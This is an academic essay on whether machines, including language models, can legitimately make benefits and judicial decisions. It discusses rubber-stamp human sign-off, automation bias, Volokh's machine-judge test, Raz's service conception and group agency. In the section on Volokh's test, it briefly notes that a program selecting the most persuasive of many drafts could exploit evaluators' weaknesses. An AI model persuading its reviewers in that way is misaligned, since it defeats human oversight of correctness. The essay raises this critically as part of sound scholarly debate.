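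The accountability rule changes the moral-agency requirement so that a moral agent must be accountable for each decision but need not make it. A machine can then do much of the work. Schmitz and Bryson also base accountability on responsiveness to penalties, which an official could have without much of a conscience. The stewardship rule gives conscience a more definite role, since people who refuse improper orders are usually moved by a sense of right and wrong. The workforce as a whole fills that role, so a conscientious official need not handle every claim.

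### The clerk who signs everything

The easiest way for an agency to claim that people remain in charge is to have someone approve each output. Suppose a clerk signs four hundred of the machine's letters a day, including the tenant's. Formally, the machine only recommends, and the clerk, who has a conscience and moral judgement, decides.

In an eight-hour day without breaks, the clerk has seventy-two seconds for each letter. If it takes ten minutes to read a file properly, the clerk could read forty-eight a day, and the agency would need between eight and nine clerks to read the files behind the letters that one clerk now signs. The agency has therefore decided in advance that nobody will consider most of the claims, however conscientious the clerk is.

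The arrangement does badly against Schmitz and Bryson's rules. The clerk can be held accountable by name, but not justly, because the clerk has no real discretion. The bank statements are in the file, so the outputs could in principle be verified, but the clerk has no time to do it. The agency also gets none of the variety of judgement that stewardship requires, because a strict clerk and a lenient one would sign the same letters.

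The clerk would have signed the letter whether the machine recommended refusing the tenant's claim or paying it, so the machine's output, rather than the clerk's signature, determines whether the tenant gets the money. That is a good reason to say that the machine is deciding. Ministers also often sign documents they have not read, and we treat those documents as the government's decisions. But officials with authority have usually studied the matter before a minister signs, whereas nobody with authority has considered the tenant's claim.

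Giving the clerk more time would help, but perhaps less than expected. Schmitz and Bryson point to research on "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's output indiscriminately, and note that systems that communicate in natural language are especially likely to sway people. A clerk who reads the machine's well-written refusal before opening the file already has a conclusion in mind and a reason to stop looking. If clerks have to write an explanation only when they overrule the machine, disagreeing also takes more effort than agreeing. An agency that wants real review could have clerks decide some claims before seeing the machine's recommendation, and could include a few deliberately wrong letters to check whether clerks notice.

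Officials can also authorise a decision earlier, which may serve the tenant better than a signature. Suppose that before switching the machine on, senior officials tested it on a range of invented claims and noticed that it counted money for disability equipment as available. They could debate that interpretation, conclude that the law requires it, publish it as guidance and defend it before a parliamentary committee. When the machine later refused the tenant, it would be carrying out a decision that officials had already made on the point in dispute. The officials would be like the woman who wrote her own letter and paid someone else to read it out. Dorfman and Harel would also want citizens to have had a chance to debate and challenge the guidance, which publishing it would make possible.

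This solution covers only the questions that officials have thought of. Sooner or later a claimant will have savings that the guidance doesn't cover, such as a fund that neighbours raised for a child's operation. If the machine settles that claim by itself, nobody will have authorised its answer. The agency can program the machine to pass such claims to a person, but it then relies on the machine to detect new questions.

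## Whether good decisions are enough

Suppose the machine settles the claim about the child's operation without any official authorising its answer. The answer is right, and over thousands of such claims the machine is right more often than the agency's caseworkers. Some people think nothing more is needed. They deny premise 1 outright because they think that what matters is how well people are governed, and that an official's conscience is valuable only if it leads to better decisions.

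Those who think good decisions are enough can point to what people lose when human judgement is slow and scarce. A right to a human decision does little for a litigant who dies before the case is heard. Tasioulas, who disagrees with them, cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil.

### Volokh's test

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes choosing machine judges as a sensible employer chooses staff, by looking at their work. He names his test after John Henry, the railway worker in an American folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions on the same ten cases. A panel of experts then assesses the opinions without knowing which ones the program wrote. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It need not match the best judge, since most litigants will never appear before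 that judge.

The panel's measure is persuasion, by which Volokh means that the experts must come to believe the result is correct. Lawyers often use the word to mean only that an argument is well made. Volokh thinks it would be odd for the experts to tell a judge, "You keep persuading me that you are right, but you are bad at judging." He also argues that anyone who can build a program that writes winning briefs can build a judge. The program would write the best argument for each possible outcome and choose the outcome with the most persuasive one.

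Volokh would introduce machine judges gradually. Courts would first use programs to draft opinions for human judges, and let a program decide cases itself only after judges had consistently found its drafts convincing. Meanwhile, businesses could test machine judging by agreeing to machine arbitration. GPT-5's perfect score in the choice-of-law experiment does not mean it passed the test, because correct outcomes do not show that its opinions would persuade experts.

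Ten cases are too few to reveal rare mistakes. A program that goes badly wrong in one case in twenty has about a 60% chance of getting through ten cases without an error. A longer test would solve that problem, but persuasion would still be an imperfect guide to correctness. Volokh concedes that the experts will have biases and fall for fallacies, but replies that the same is true when people choose human judges. Human candidates, however, differ only moderately in how well they argue. A program that picks the most convincing of a million drafts may find arguments that exploit the panel's weaknesses, and the experts would be too convinced to notice.

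### Complying and conforming

Some critics object that judging means following rules, and that a machine cannot follow rules because it does not share the human way of life that gives them meaning. Volokh responds by imagining two machine judges. Judge Hal is programmed with the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and uses an algorithm to screen them by comparing each with binding precedents. If experts find Robby's opinions more faithful to the law than Hal's, Volokh would appoint Robby, because he judges whether a machine follows rules by the opinions it produces.

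Tasioulas describes this as a preference for conforming to rules over complying with them. Complying with a rule means being guided by it, while conforming means only doing what it requires. A driver who brakes because the light is red complies with the rule, while one whose engine happens to stall at the light only conforms to it. Volokh thinks a judge need only conform. In his view, a judge's oath and sense of responsibility are valuable as means to fair and sound results, so a machine that produces such results without them lacks nothing important.

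Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to ask why a car stopped at a red light. A driver who braked for the light will probably brake at the next one, but if the car stopped because its engine stalled, there is no reason to expect it to stop again. Similarly, a program may conform to the law in every test case because of some feature those cases happen to share, and then fail to conform when that feature is missing. Testing on varied and unusual cases can reduce this worry, but it would not satisfy Purves and colleagues, who think that acting for the right reasons matters even when the result is certain to be the same.

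### The "AI fallacy" and noise

Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, calls it the "AI fallacy" to assume that machines can do people's work only by copying how people do it. As Tasioulas reports, Susskind wants courts to ask whether a machine can match the standard of human judges by its own methods, such as processing vast amounts of data. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that a machine must judge badly because it does not think like a lawyer, but it does not answer people who value the human way of deciding for its own sake.

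The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that human judgement is worse than most people realise, because it is noisy. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions that ought to be the same, unlike bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Sunstein and his co-authors Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony point out that a judge may be harsher after their football team loses, that some judges are harsher than others in general, and that judges who are equally harsh on average may be harsh towards different groups.

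The United States asylum system allocated applications to judges at random, and one judge admitted 5% of applicants while another admitted 88%. Because the allocation was random, differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain the gap, so for many of them the choice of judge probably decided whether they could stay. Sunstein argues that an algorithm would give the same answer to the same application on any day of the week.

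That is true of a program that always turns the same input into the same output. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently, although engineers can remove most of this variation. A more serious limitation, which Sunstein accepts, is that consistent decisions can still be wrong. The asylum figures do not show which judge was closer to the law, and a program that consistently refused 95% of applicants would be free of noise but might be terribly unjust. Tasioulas also points out that some variation is lawful, as when two judges choose different sentences within the range a statute permits. The principle of treating like cases alike still counts against such variation.

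Research on bail decisions provides some evidence about outcomes as well as consistency. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, relies on a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained an algorithm on records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In simulations, replacing judges with the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates and re-arrests by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could also have cut crime while reducing racial disparities. Judges apparently gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky defendants charged with minor offences and jailing safer ones charged with serious offences.

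These figures are estimates, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Bail is also unusually favourable to machines, since a court releases people partly on a prediction that later events can confirm or refute. No later event can show whether money for a wheelchair was "available". But Winter reasonably draws the general conclusion that a machine need only do better than people to be worth using, and that a state may even have a duty to use one that does.

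Machines could also make the law easier to plan around. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a democracy founded in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and an official language model, Judge.AI, applies them. The model also gives advisory opinions in advance. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a statute as written, ought to welcome it. Under such a system, the tenant could have asked whether wheelchair savings would count before starting to save. Tasioulas wants law that people can plan around, so he would have to count this in the machine's favour.

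### Authority as a service

All this gives a government reasons to install the machine, but it does not explain why the tenant should treat the refusal as final. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) observes that useful systems do not automatically win public acceptance, and cites the backlash against social media. Showing that people *ought* to accept a system's decisions requires a further argument. The best-known such argument is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception.

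In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how subjecting one's will to somebody else's could ever be justified. His answer combines three theses:

- **The normal justification thesis.** Someone normally has authority over you if you would act more in line with the reasons that apply to you by treating their directives as binding than by working out those reasons for yourself.
- **The dependence thesis.** An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
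- **The pre-emption thesis.** A directive replaces some of your own reasons, so you should not weigh it alongside them as one more consideration.

The reasons need not be selfish. The tenant has a reason to want the money, but may also have a reason not to take more than a fair share of a limited fund. Kirby (2017) notes in *The Service Conception* that, for Raz, a person can have a reason without knowing it. An authority can therefore serve the tenant while refusing what the tenant wants.

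The pre-emption thesis may seem extreme, since it would be natural to give the machine's answer a lot of weight and then make up one's own mind. An example shows why this can be a mistake. Suppose a claimant faces a hundred yes-or-no questions about what the benefit rules require, such as whether to report a gift from a relative. The claimant would answer 70 correctly and the machine 90, and their errors are independent. The answers then divide like this:

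| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimant right** | 63 | 7 |
| **Claimant wrong** | 27 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions, and the machine is right on 27 of those. A claimant who always defers to the machine gets 90 answers right. A claimant who overrides it in a random half of the disagreements keeps the 63 answers on which both are right and gains half of the 34, which makes 80. Overriding the machine at random therefore throws away half the benefit of having it. (The 80 does not depend on the errors being independent. With yes-or-no questions, this policy always gives the midpoint between the two success rates.)

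Overriding the machine helps only if the claimant can tell when it is likely to be wrong. If the claimant overrides it on five of the seven questions where only the claimant is right, and on only two of the 27 where only the machine is right, the score rises to 93. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, uses this kind of possibility to object to Raz. Himma argues that if you can benefit from your doctor's knowledge by giving the doctor's opinion great weight, it is irrational to surrender your own judgement as well. He accepts that surrender may be wise when the gap in knowledge is so large that second-guessing would be dangerous, but denies that this is the normal case.

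How far Himma's objection applies depends on the kind of mistakes the machine makes. A claimant who sees that it has mistaken a loan for a gift has good grounds to override its answer, but one who merely dislikes the answer does not. An agency could allow for this by making the machine's answers binding unless the claimant can show an error of fact.

The service conception also gives the machine different authority over different people. A welfare lawyer who would answer 95 of the questions correctly would do worse by deferring to the machine, so on this argument it has no authority over her in these matters. Raz accepts such results. Himma reports that Raz thinks even reasonably just states claim more authority than they have. An agency that binds every claimant equally would therefore need another reason to bind the lawyer, such as the need for a single settled answer.

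### Whether a machine has a view

Raz thinks that some things are of the wrong kind to have authority, however useful they are, so he need not grant authority to every sufficiently reliable machine. An authority must be able to communicate with the people it directs. A river has no authority over people who follow it to the sea, even if it is a perfect guide, because it cannot order them to follow it.

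*On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View* (Leiter, 2010) discusses two more of Raz's conditions. First, people must be able to understand a directive without reopening the questions it was supposed to settle. The tenant's letter meets this condition, but a letter telling the tenant to keep "whatever savings it would be fair to keep" would not. Second, a directive must be, or at least be presented as, someone's view of what its subjects ought to do. This condition is harder for a machine to meet, because it is unclear whether the machine has a view.

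The machine classifies wheelchair money as available, does so consistently when the claim is reworded, and can produce arguments for the classification. If having a view means being disposed to do such things, the machine has one. But a view might instead be a position that someone takes up and regards as correct. Owens's *What Is the Problem with Authority* defines commanding someone as communicating an intention to put them under an obligation by that very act. On this definition, a machine that only produces the words of a command has not commanded anyone.

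Volokh says that a machine judge has no "real views", which he considers harmless because a judge without views cannot be insincere or rule to please the voters. But if Raz is right, nobody can be bound by a ruling that expresses no one's view, and this threatens the machine's authority. Anyone who wants to combine Volokh's test with Raz's theory must therefore find someone other than the machine whose view the ruling expresses.

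The officials who installed the machine are the most obvious people whose views its decisions could express. Leiter considers a similar suggestion about legal systems that treat some principles as law because they are morally correct. Raz objects that such principles might express nobody's view. Leiter's student Lisa Christensen Gee pointed out that officials who apply this moral test do hold the view that principles which pass it should count as law. Leiter replies that this is a view about the test, not about each principle that passes it.

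The same reply applies to the agency. Its senior officials may believe that the machine's answers should stand, but they have no view about the tenant's wheelchair money unless they have considered such savings themselves.

Raz's phrase "or be presented as" makes the condition easier to meet. A statute counts as the legislature's view even if many members voted for it without reading it, and the tenant's letter presents the refusal as the agency's view because it carries the agency's name. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), on law-making with generative AI, describes authority in Raz's terms as issuing directives under a claim to legitimate authority. A machine can print such a claim, but if printing it were enough, the condition would exclude very little, and it would be hard to see why Raz thought it important.

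The dependence thesis raises the same difficulty. Kirby takes it to require that directives come from the authority's own attempt to weigh its subjects' reasons. A machine that merely produces the right answers would fail on this reading, though it might pass if directives only had to correspond to those reasons. Raz sometimes favours the stricter reading, as when he says, in a passage Himma quotes, that a justified authority is more likely than its subjects "to act correctly for the right reasons".

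Even on the strict reading, Raz's conditions do not explicitly require a conscience. They require something that can weigh reasons and reach a view, which an official who felt no guilt could perhaps do. They would require moral agency only where the reasons to be weighed are moral ones that nobody could understand without a conscience. Whether such reasons exist is the earlier dispute about judgement, which the service conception does not settle.

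Himma (2024) argues in *The Nature of Authority* that authoritative instructions, by their nature, come from personal and rational beings, which excludes machines more directly if they are not persons. But he is analysing how people use the word "authority", and treats when authority is morally justified as a separate question. If he is right about the word, perhaps people should stop calling the machine an authority, but the tenant would still need to know whether to treat its refusal as final.

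### Deciding for oneself

Raz adds an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. Tasioulas gives the example of choosing a life partner, which people have reason to do themselves even if a kind parent or a government data analyst would choose better. The tenant likewise has reason to decide whether a new wheelchair matters more than a larger flat, and a machine would not have legitimate authority to impose its answer even if that answer were the best one.

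The tenant cannot reasonably expect to decide alone what "available savings" means, because the answer affects everyone who pays into the fund or claims from it. So the independence condition protects the tenant's private choices but does not by itself bar the machine from making benefits decisions.

The public might also have a reason to decide some things for itself. Lazar argues that power should serve the right ends, follow the right procedures and be in the right hands, because otherwise people do not govern themselves collectively. He thinks employees of private technology companies lack the authority to settle matters that belong to public health authorities, even if they weigh the relevant values correctly. His argument extends Raz's condition from a person's own life to a community's laws. On his view, good decisions are not enough for authority, whether a machine or a well-informed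 engineer makes them.

Raz wrote in 2006 that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", since people cannot reliably benefit from an authority they have no good reason to trust. Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work support the opposite view. If the 2006 statement is right, even an excellent machine has no authority over the tenant while the agency keeps the machine's error rates secret. The agency could fix this by publishing independent tests, so the problem does not depend on whether the machine has a conscience.

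### Knowing better and being in charge

Himma's main objection, stated in his title, is that being smarter than someone does not give you a right to tell them what to do. Your doctor knows more than you about your health, and you may be foolish to ignore the doctor's advice. But you do the doctor no wrong by ignoring it, and the doctor may not punish you. A state claims much more authority than a doctor does, because it imposes duties and backs them with force.

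Himma uses the example of parents to explain what is missing. A sixteen-year-old who steals from a neighbour violates a duty owed to the neighbour, but it would still normally be wrong for the neighbour to punish the teenager, however wise the neighbour might be about raising children. The parents may do so because the teenager owes them obedience. Himma concludes that a right to rule requires that people owe the ruler a duty of obedience, and that reliability does not create this duty.

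If Himma is right that deference must be owed to the authority itself, it is hard to see how the machine could rule anybody, since it is doubtful that people can owe a machine anything. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, rejects that condition, but he agrees that it can be rational to defer to someone who has no standing to demand it. A stranger who orders a smoker in the street to stop is right about the smoker's health, but the smoker may still fairly ask, "Just who do you think you are?"

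Someone who knows benefits law has no authority to decide a neighbour's claim, and would gain none by buying an exact copy of the benefits agency's machine. The copy would be as accurate as the original, so the original's authority cannot come from accuracy alone.

Raz can reasonably reply that claimants need a single answer that everyone will act on, and that only the agency's machine can provide it, because only the agency controls the fund. Following the neighbour's copy would therefore not help the tenant do what they have reason to do. This answers the objection about the copy, but it makes the machine's authority depend on the agency's position. It also leaves open how the agency came to hold that position rightfully.

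The political philosopher David Estlund makes a similar objection to *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. He accepts that some people are better than others at political decisions, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. According to *Why not Rule by Algorithms?* (Kapelner, 2019), Estlund argues that coercive power must be justifiable to every reasonable point of view. People might reasonably suspect that the experts have hidden biases, perhaps because most come from wealthy families, and that these biases do more harm than the experts' knowledge does good. Even unbiased experts would face this objection, because reasonable people could still doubt that they were unbiased.

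Many people have the same suspicion about algorithms, with equally good reason. But Estlund also thinks that people who object to unequal rule in itself cannot ignore competence. He compares their claim with the right not to be treated paternalistically, which may lapse or be overridden when someone is bad enough at a certain kind of decision and someone else is much better at it. If human officials wrongly refused half of all valid claims, it would be hard to defend insisting on being governed by them. So the service conception may be right about extreme cases but wrong about ordinary ones, where human officials are worse than the machine but still tolerably good.

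### Being ruled by a person or by a thing

Another objection to rule by experts is that it makes everyone else their inferiors. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks this concern about equality is what justifies democracy. If citizens have an equal say, no citizen is under another's command, and in a sense nobody rules over anybody. A wise and kind aristocracy would fail this standard even if its decisions were excellent.

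Kapelner asks whether the objection also applies to algorithms. He imagines a society in which a cluster of programs has gradually taken over legislation, government and perhaps the courts. The programs govern better than people would, and their makers can neither control them nor precisely predict what they will do. Together, the programs do not form a mind with wishes of its own. Kapelner argues that nobody in this society is subject to another's private will, because the programs have none, and that their rule is no worse than democracy as far as equality is concerned.

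Kapelner rejects it anyway, because it would make people unfree. He imagines a scientist who implants a chip in someone's brain. Whenever the person has to make a career decision, the chip switches off their ability to deliberate and picks an option at random. The scientist does not control the person's career and may never meet them again, but the person has lost some freedom because their will no longer makes a difference. In Kapelner's view, algorithms that settled all political questions would do the same to citizens. This would count as unfreedom because people made the arrangement and could change it, unlike their inability to breathe in outer space.

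The objection is persuasive about the society Kapelner describes, but it applies less well to the tenant. The tenant can still vote for a party that promises to exempt disability equipment, and an elected legislature can change the savings rule. The tenant has little influence over this particular refusal, but would have just as little if a caseworker decided. Kapelner warns that partial automation can also weaken democratic control, and the danger is greatest where the machine settles questions that the legislature left open. Even then, citizens would regain much of their influence if the legislature could easily overrule the machine's answers.

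It is debatable whether being ruled by a thing is worse than being ruled by a superior person. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *Emile* (1762) that dependence on things does not harm freedom, whereas dependence on people corrupts both master and servant. A machine does not enjoy its power or expect gratitude, and the tenant need not flatter it. But a superior person might be moved by an argument nobody had anticipated, or be ashamed of having ignored it. People can also resent such a ruler and organise against them, while people angry at a machine have no obvious target.

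Which is worse probably depends on whether people have other ways to contest the decision. If the tenant can appeal and citizens can change the rules, they have less need of a ruler who is open to persuasion, and the machine has the advantage of being nobody's superior. If they can do neither, a human ruler at least leaves them someone to plead with. In practice, people usually control the machine as well. If a minister or a software company can quietly adjust it, the tenant is subject to their will, and Kolodny's concern about equality applies again.

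On the equality objection alone, giving the machine a conscience could make its authority harder to justify. Suppose engineers gave it moral understanding, aims of its own and the ability to take responsibility for its decisions. It would then meet the moral-agency requirement and could understand the tenant's complaint about the wheelchair. But it would also have a will to which people could be subject, so the tenant would have gained a superior. Kapelner says that rule by such an artificial person would not differ much from ordinary epistocracy.

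## Officials, companies and states without a conscience

People already live under authorities that seem to have no conscience. A state feels no pity for the people it taxes, and a few judges are presumably incapable of remorse. If even one such authority is legitimate, legitimate authority does not require a conscience, and premise 1 looks false.

An authority is a counterexample to the moral-agency requirement only if it is legitimate and lacks the required capacity. Defenders can dispute either point. They can also choose whether to require a conscience, the ability to act on moral reasons from any motive, or the capacity to feel.

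### A judge without remorse

Suppose a judge is a psychopath who has never felt pity or remorse, and sending people to prison doesn't trouble her. But she wants to be thought the best lawyer on the court, so she reads every file, applies the law correctly and explains her rulings clearly. After twenty years, a psychiatric report leaks and the public learns of her condition.

Few people would conclude that her judgments were void and that the courts must undo thousands of divorces and prison sentences. Weber's description of modern officialdom in *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, an extract from *Economy and Society*, explains why. Rules give an office its authority and set the limits of that authority, people may hold the office if they meet general qualifications, and anyone who disputes a decision can appeal to a higher office. The official's feelings are irrelevant. By these standards, the judge's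 rulings bind because the state appointed her properly and she kept within her powers.

Weber was describing how offices work, however, and a legally valid decision may still lack legitimacy. When an official's appointment is later found to be defective, common-law courts usually uphold the official's past acts because people have relied on those acts. This protects the public without implying that the official ever had a right to decide. The judge's past rulings might stand for the same reason.

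A better test is whether she should be allowed to hear future cases. A defendant who knew about the report might well ask for another judge. People would also be disturbed if a ministry had deliberately sought out a psychopath, as they would be if an army recruited the uncaring soldier in Purves and colleagues' example. If we set aside any fear that she will cheat, the remaining objection is that she does not care what prison does to people. That is a good reason to prefer another candidate, but a much weaker reason for a convicted thief to say that the sentence she gave him is not binding, when a kinder judge would have had to impose the same one.

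The judge may also have more awareness than she first appears to. The argument against machines involves three kinds: awareness of oneself, of others and of the consequences of one's acts. She knows her own habits and feels pride and pain. She knows that other people have feelings, often predicts them accurately, and understands what a prison sentence will do to a family. But other people's distress does not distress her. A defender of the argument could say that awareness of others means such fellow feeling, but it is hard to see why a judge needs it to divide up a bankrupt company's assets.

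Premise 2 makes awareness necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, so she could have all three kinds and still not be a moral agent. Alrawashdeh doubts that psychopaths are moral agents. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a test that is easier to apply, under which we can hold an agent responsible if it can judge what is right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements, has access to the information it needs, and controls its choices. The judge has the information and the control. She also knows which acts are wrong, perhaps in the way a colour-blind driver knows which traffic light means stop. But ruling correctly out of vanity may not be an appropriate response. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible for their crimes, and it would be odd for the state to treat her as a responsible agent when she is tried for a crime but not when she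 serves as a judge.

If a judge who feels no remorse is a moral agent, she is no counterexample to the strict requirement that judges be moral agents. But then moral agency does not require remorse, and nobody can exclude machines merely for lacking it. If she is not a moral agent, anyone who accepts her authority has to give up the requirement. So it is difficult to maintain that a judge must be moved by right and wrong. One can still maintain that a judge must be conscious, because she has experiences and the machine, we are assuming, does not.

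### The official who sets feelings aside

Weber (1925), in *Bureaucracy*, writes that bureaucracy comes closer to perfection the more it is "dehumanized", meaning that love, hatred and other incalculable feelings no longer affect official business. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, summarise his model as a hierarchical, rule-bound and impersonal body of disciplined professionals who hold their posts on merit. The model is an "ideal type", a deliberate simplification for studying real organisations, so Weber was not simply recommending it. He contrasts general rules with older systems in which rulers granted privileges one person at a time. Impersonality has an obvious attraction for the tenant, who does not have to win anyone's favour when general rules decide a claim.

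Weber's lecture *Politics as Vocation* (1919) gives a reason to doubt that machines would make good officials, even if good officials resemble machines. In Weber's account, an official who disagrees with an order is supposed to object first, then carry it out conscientiously if his superior insists. Weber calls this "moral discipline and self-denial" and says that the whole apparatus would fall apart without it. This discipline requires an official to overrule his own convictions, so a machine without convictions cannot exercise it.

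Still, Weber's official obeys in the end, so the claimant gets the same decision that an official who never objected would have made. Weber places personal responsibility for policy on political leaders. On his model, conscience matters when officials object to an order and when leaders answer for it, and neither requires someone with a conscience to handle every claim.

Orders also often fail to tell officials what to do. In *When the State Meets the Street*, Zacka (2017) describes his eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the north-eastern United States. On his first morning, a colleague told him to greet clients, ask whether they had an appointment and take them to the right waiting room. Then an elderly woman came in with a question, and his instructions didn't cover questions.

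The season for help with heating bills was starting, and the office had just stopped seeing people without appointments. When Zacka explained this to a man with two screaming children, the man shouted at him. Zacka wanted to drop everything and help, then wanted to put the man in his place, and finally said he was only doing his job. A few hours later, a case manager whose client had not turned up told him to send her anyone he thought needed to see her, so on his first day, as a volunteer with no formal authority, he was deciding who got help.

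Zacka concludes that even the lowest-ranking officials make moral choices, because the directives that reach them are often vague or conflicting. They have to be efficient with public money, fair between clients, responsive to each person's needs and respectful. Sending the angry father to the case manager might have been responsive, but it would have been unfair to people who had waited quietly. Under pressure, officials tend to escape such conflicts by narrowing their view of the job. Some become indifferent, some harsh enforcers, and some caregivers absorbed in their clients' needs. They can do so while remaining honest, competent and devoted to their work. Public agencies therefore rely on their staff's moral agency and put them in conditions that weaken it.

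This is good evidence that officials do more than execute rules, but weaker evidence for the moral-agency requirement, because Zacka did not compare officials with machines. His account also concerns officials who meet clients face to face and have real discretion. He distinguishes them from people who judge files in an office, as the tenant's caseworker would, and from toll collectors, who have so little discretion that automated systems have often replaced them.

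Zacka is also describing what officials need to do their work *well*. A receptionist who has become indifferent through the job can still have the authority to turn away a client without an appointment. Officials don't have less authority in the heating season than in summer, even if their moral sensitivity wears thin then. So Zacka's findings support the view that decent administration requires morally sensitive people to handle the cases that rules leave open, but not that officials need this sensitivity to have the right to decide.

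### The artificial man

The judge and the receptionist are at least human beings, but officials get their authority from the state, which is not one. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by comparing living bodies with watches, then described the state as an "artificial man" that people build for their own protection, larger and stronger than any of them. In his description, magistrates are its joints, and reward and punishment are its nerves. The book's frontispiece shows a giant whose body is made up of people.

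Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, uses Hobbes to argue that people have lived with something like AI for centuries. He describes states and companies as artificial agents that have superhuman powers but, like AI, lack a conscience. He first calls Hobbes's state a kind of robot with living parts, but decides that it is not really a robot or exactly an AI, since Hobbes never credited it with its own intelligence. It can act on a scale that no individual could match, and Hobbes meant it to work even with a fool in charge. Runciman offers the comparison partly as a warning, because states and companies have made people richer and healthier but have also produced world wars and colonial exploitation. Their lack of a conscience may be a reason to fear them more, without making machines any less frightening.

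List defines an intentional agent as something with states that work like beliefs and goals, and the ability to pursue its goals in light of its beliefs. Companies, courts and whole states can fit this definition. List thinks their agency is real, because social scientists cannot explain what such bodies do without attributing aims to them. Some also pass his test for responsibility, because they have procedures, such as ethics committees and compliance departments, for judging whether a policy is permissible and acting on the answer.

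Yet a ministry has no conscious experience. List argues that organisations lack the dense integration of information that seems to support consciousness in brains, and he denies that moral agency requires consciousness. If he is right, a state can be a moral agent in a functional sense without feeling anything. If whatever holds authority had to be conscious, no state would have the right to rule. Few people other than anarchists would accept that conclusion, since most people who think that any authority is legitimate think that some states are.

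### Whether the human members make the difference

Defenders of the requirement can reply that a state acts only through people. For a ministry to reject a claim, somebody must write the rule and somebody must apply it or set up the means of applying it. Each of these people can refuse, resign or take the blame. On this view, the state relies on its members' consciences. List grants part of this point, noting that human beings make up a group agent but usually only design and deploy an AI system. He also discusses the objection that an organisation responds to moral reasons only because some of its members do.

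A group's decision can nevertheless differ from what its members think. Suppose three people hear a claimant's appeal. The agency must pay if the claimant's savings are within the limit and the tenancy is genuine, and the three hold these views:

| | Savings within limit? | Tenancy genuine? | Pay the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ahmed** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Brown** | Yes | No | No |
| **Clark** | No | Yes | No |
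| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The claimant loses by two votes to one if the panel votes on the result, but wins if the panel votes on each condition and applies the law to the answers.

With a third condition, such as living in the district, the panel can reach a decision that every member rejects. Suppose Ahmed doubts only the residence, Brown only the tenancy and Clark only the savings. Each would refuse the claim, but every condition passes by two votes to one, so the panel pays. List points to formal results about such procedures and notes that in extreme cases no member shares the group's view.

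This is awkward for anyone who wants each ruling to be a particular person's decision. None of the panel's three members could honestly say "I decided that the agency should pay", the kind of answer Tasioulas expects from a judge. If a directive must be someone's view, as Raz holds, this one can only be the view of the panel. Yet few people would deny that the ruling binds the agency.

Blame can be just as hard to trace to individuals. List recalls the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody's legal responsibility seemed to match the disaster. People who rely on being able to blame an organisation's members therefore cannot assume that some member will always deserve enough blame.

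The panel example shows that a legitimate decision need not be any moral agent's own view, but moral agents may still need to take part in making it. Nobody on the panel endorses the result, but three people have read the file, judged each condition and accepted a procedure for combining their answers. Any of them could protest that the result was absurd, ask for a fresh vote or resign. In the tenant's case nobody could do any of this, because nobody looked at the file.

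List responds that the organisation as a whole must be able to respond to moral reasons, but that it doesn't matter how its parts bring this about. Circuits might then serve as well as committee members. This is plausible if the members' consciences matter only because they help the organisation respond well. But people may also matter because they can refuse to take part. Schmitz and Bryson worry about losing that check on a bad government, and their worry remains even if every ordinary decision stays the same.

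### Licences for machines

List would have regulators treat powerful organisations and autonomous AI systems in much the same way. An organisation could operate in a high-stakes setting only if it had structures that made it fit to bear responsibility. An autonomous system would have to function as a moral agent or have legal representatives who took full responsibility for its actions. Insurance or other assets could guarantee compensation. List wants to stop people from escaping blame by saying "the algorithm did it".

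This proposal is weaker than the strict moral-agency requirement because a legal representative can be enough. List seems uneasy about relying on representatives alone, since he says that society must decide whether to admit genuine decision-makers without "at least a modicum of moral agency". The proposal also deals mainly with harm, so it offers little to the tenant, whose refusal was correct, as is true of other liability rules. Accepting liability for a machine can close a responsibility gap without giving the machine a right to decide.

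Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR* (international relations), compares human, institutional and "synthetic" moral agents. For her, a moral agent must be able to reflect on its reasons and act on the outcome. An institution qualifies if it has an identity beyond that of its members, lasts over time and conceives of itself as a unit. It also needs a way to carry out its decisions and a decision procedure that can review its reasons and commit it to policies that some or all of its members oppose. None of these conditions involves consciousness. Most states meet them, but the G7, an informal grouping of governments, does not.

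Even so, Erskine argued in 2024 that no existing machine qualified, because none had *reflexive autonomy*, the ability to evaluate and revise the instructions that guide it and to act on reasons of its own. A state shows this ability when it reviews a failed policy and changes its rules. The tenant's machine inferred for itself what "available" covers, but that does not mean it can evaluate whether the savings rule is worth applying. On Erskine's account, then, the example of the state answers the objection that machines feel nothing, but not the objection that they lack reflexive autonomy.

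A machine that met her standard would have reflexive autonomy, so it could choose to break the rules, as a human official can. A benefits agency that mainly wanted the law applied reliably might therefore prefer a machine that was not a moral agent.

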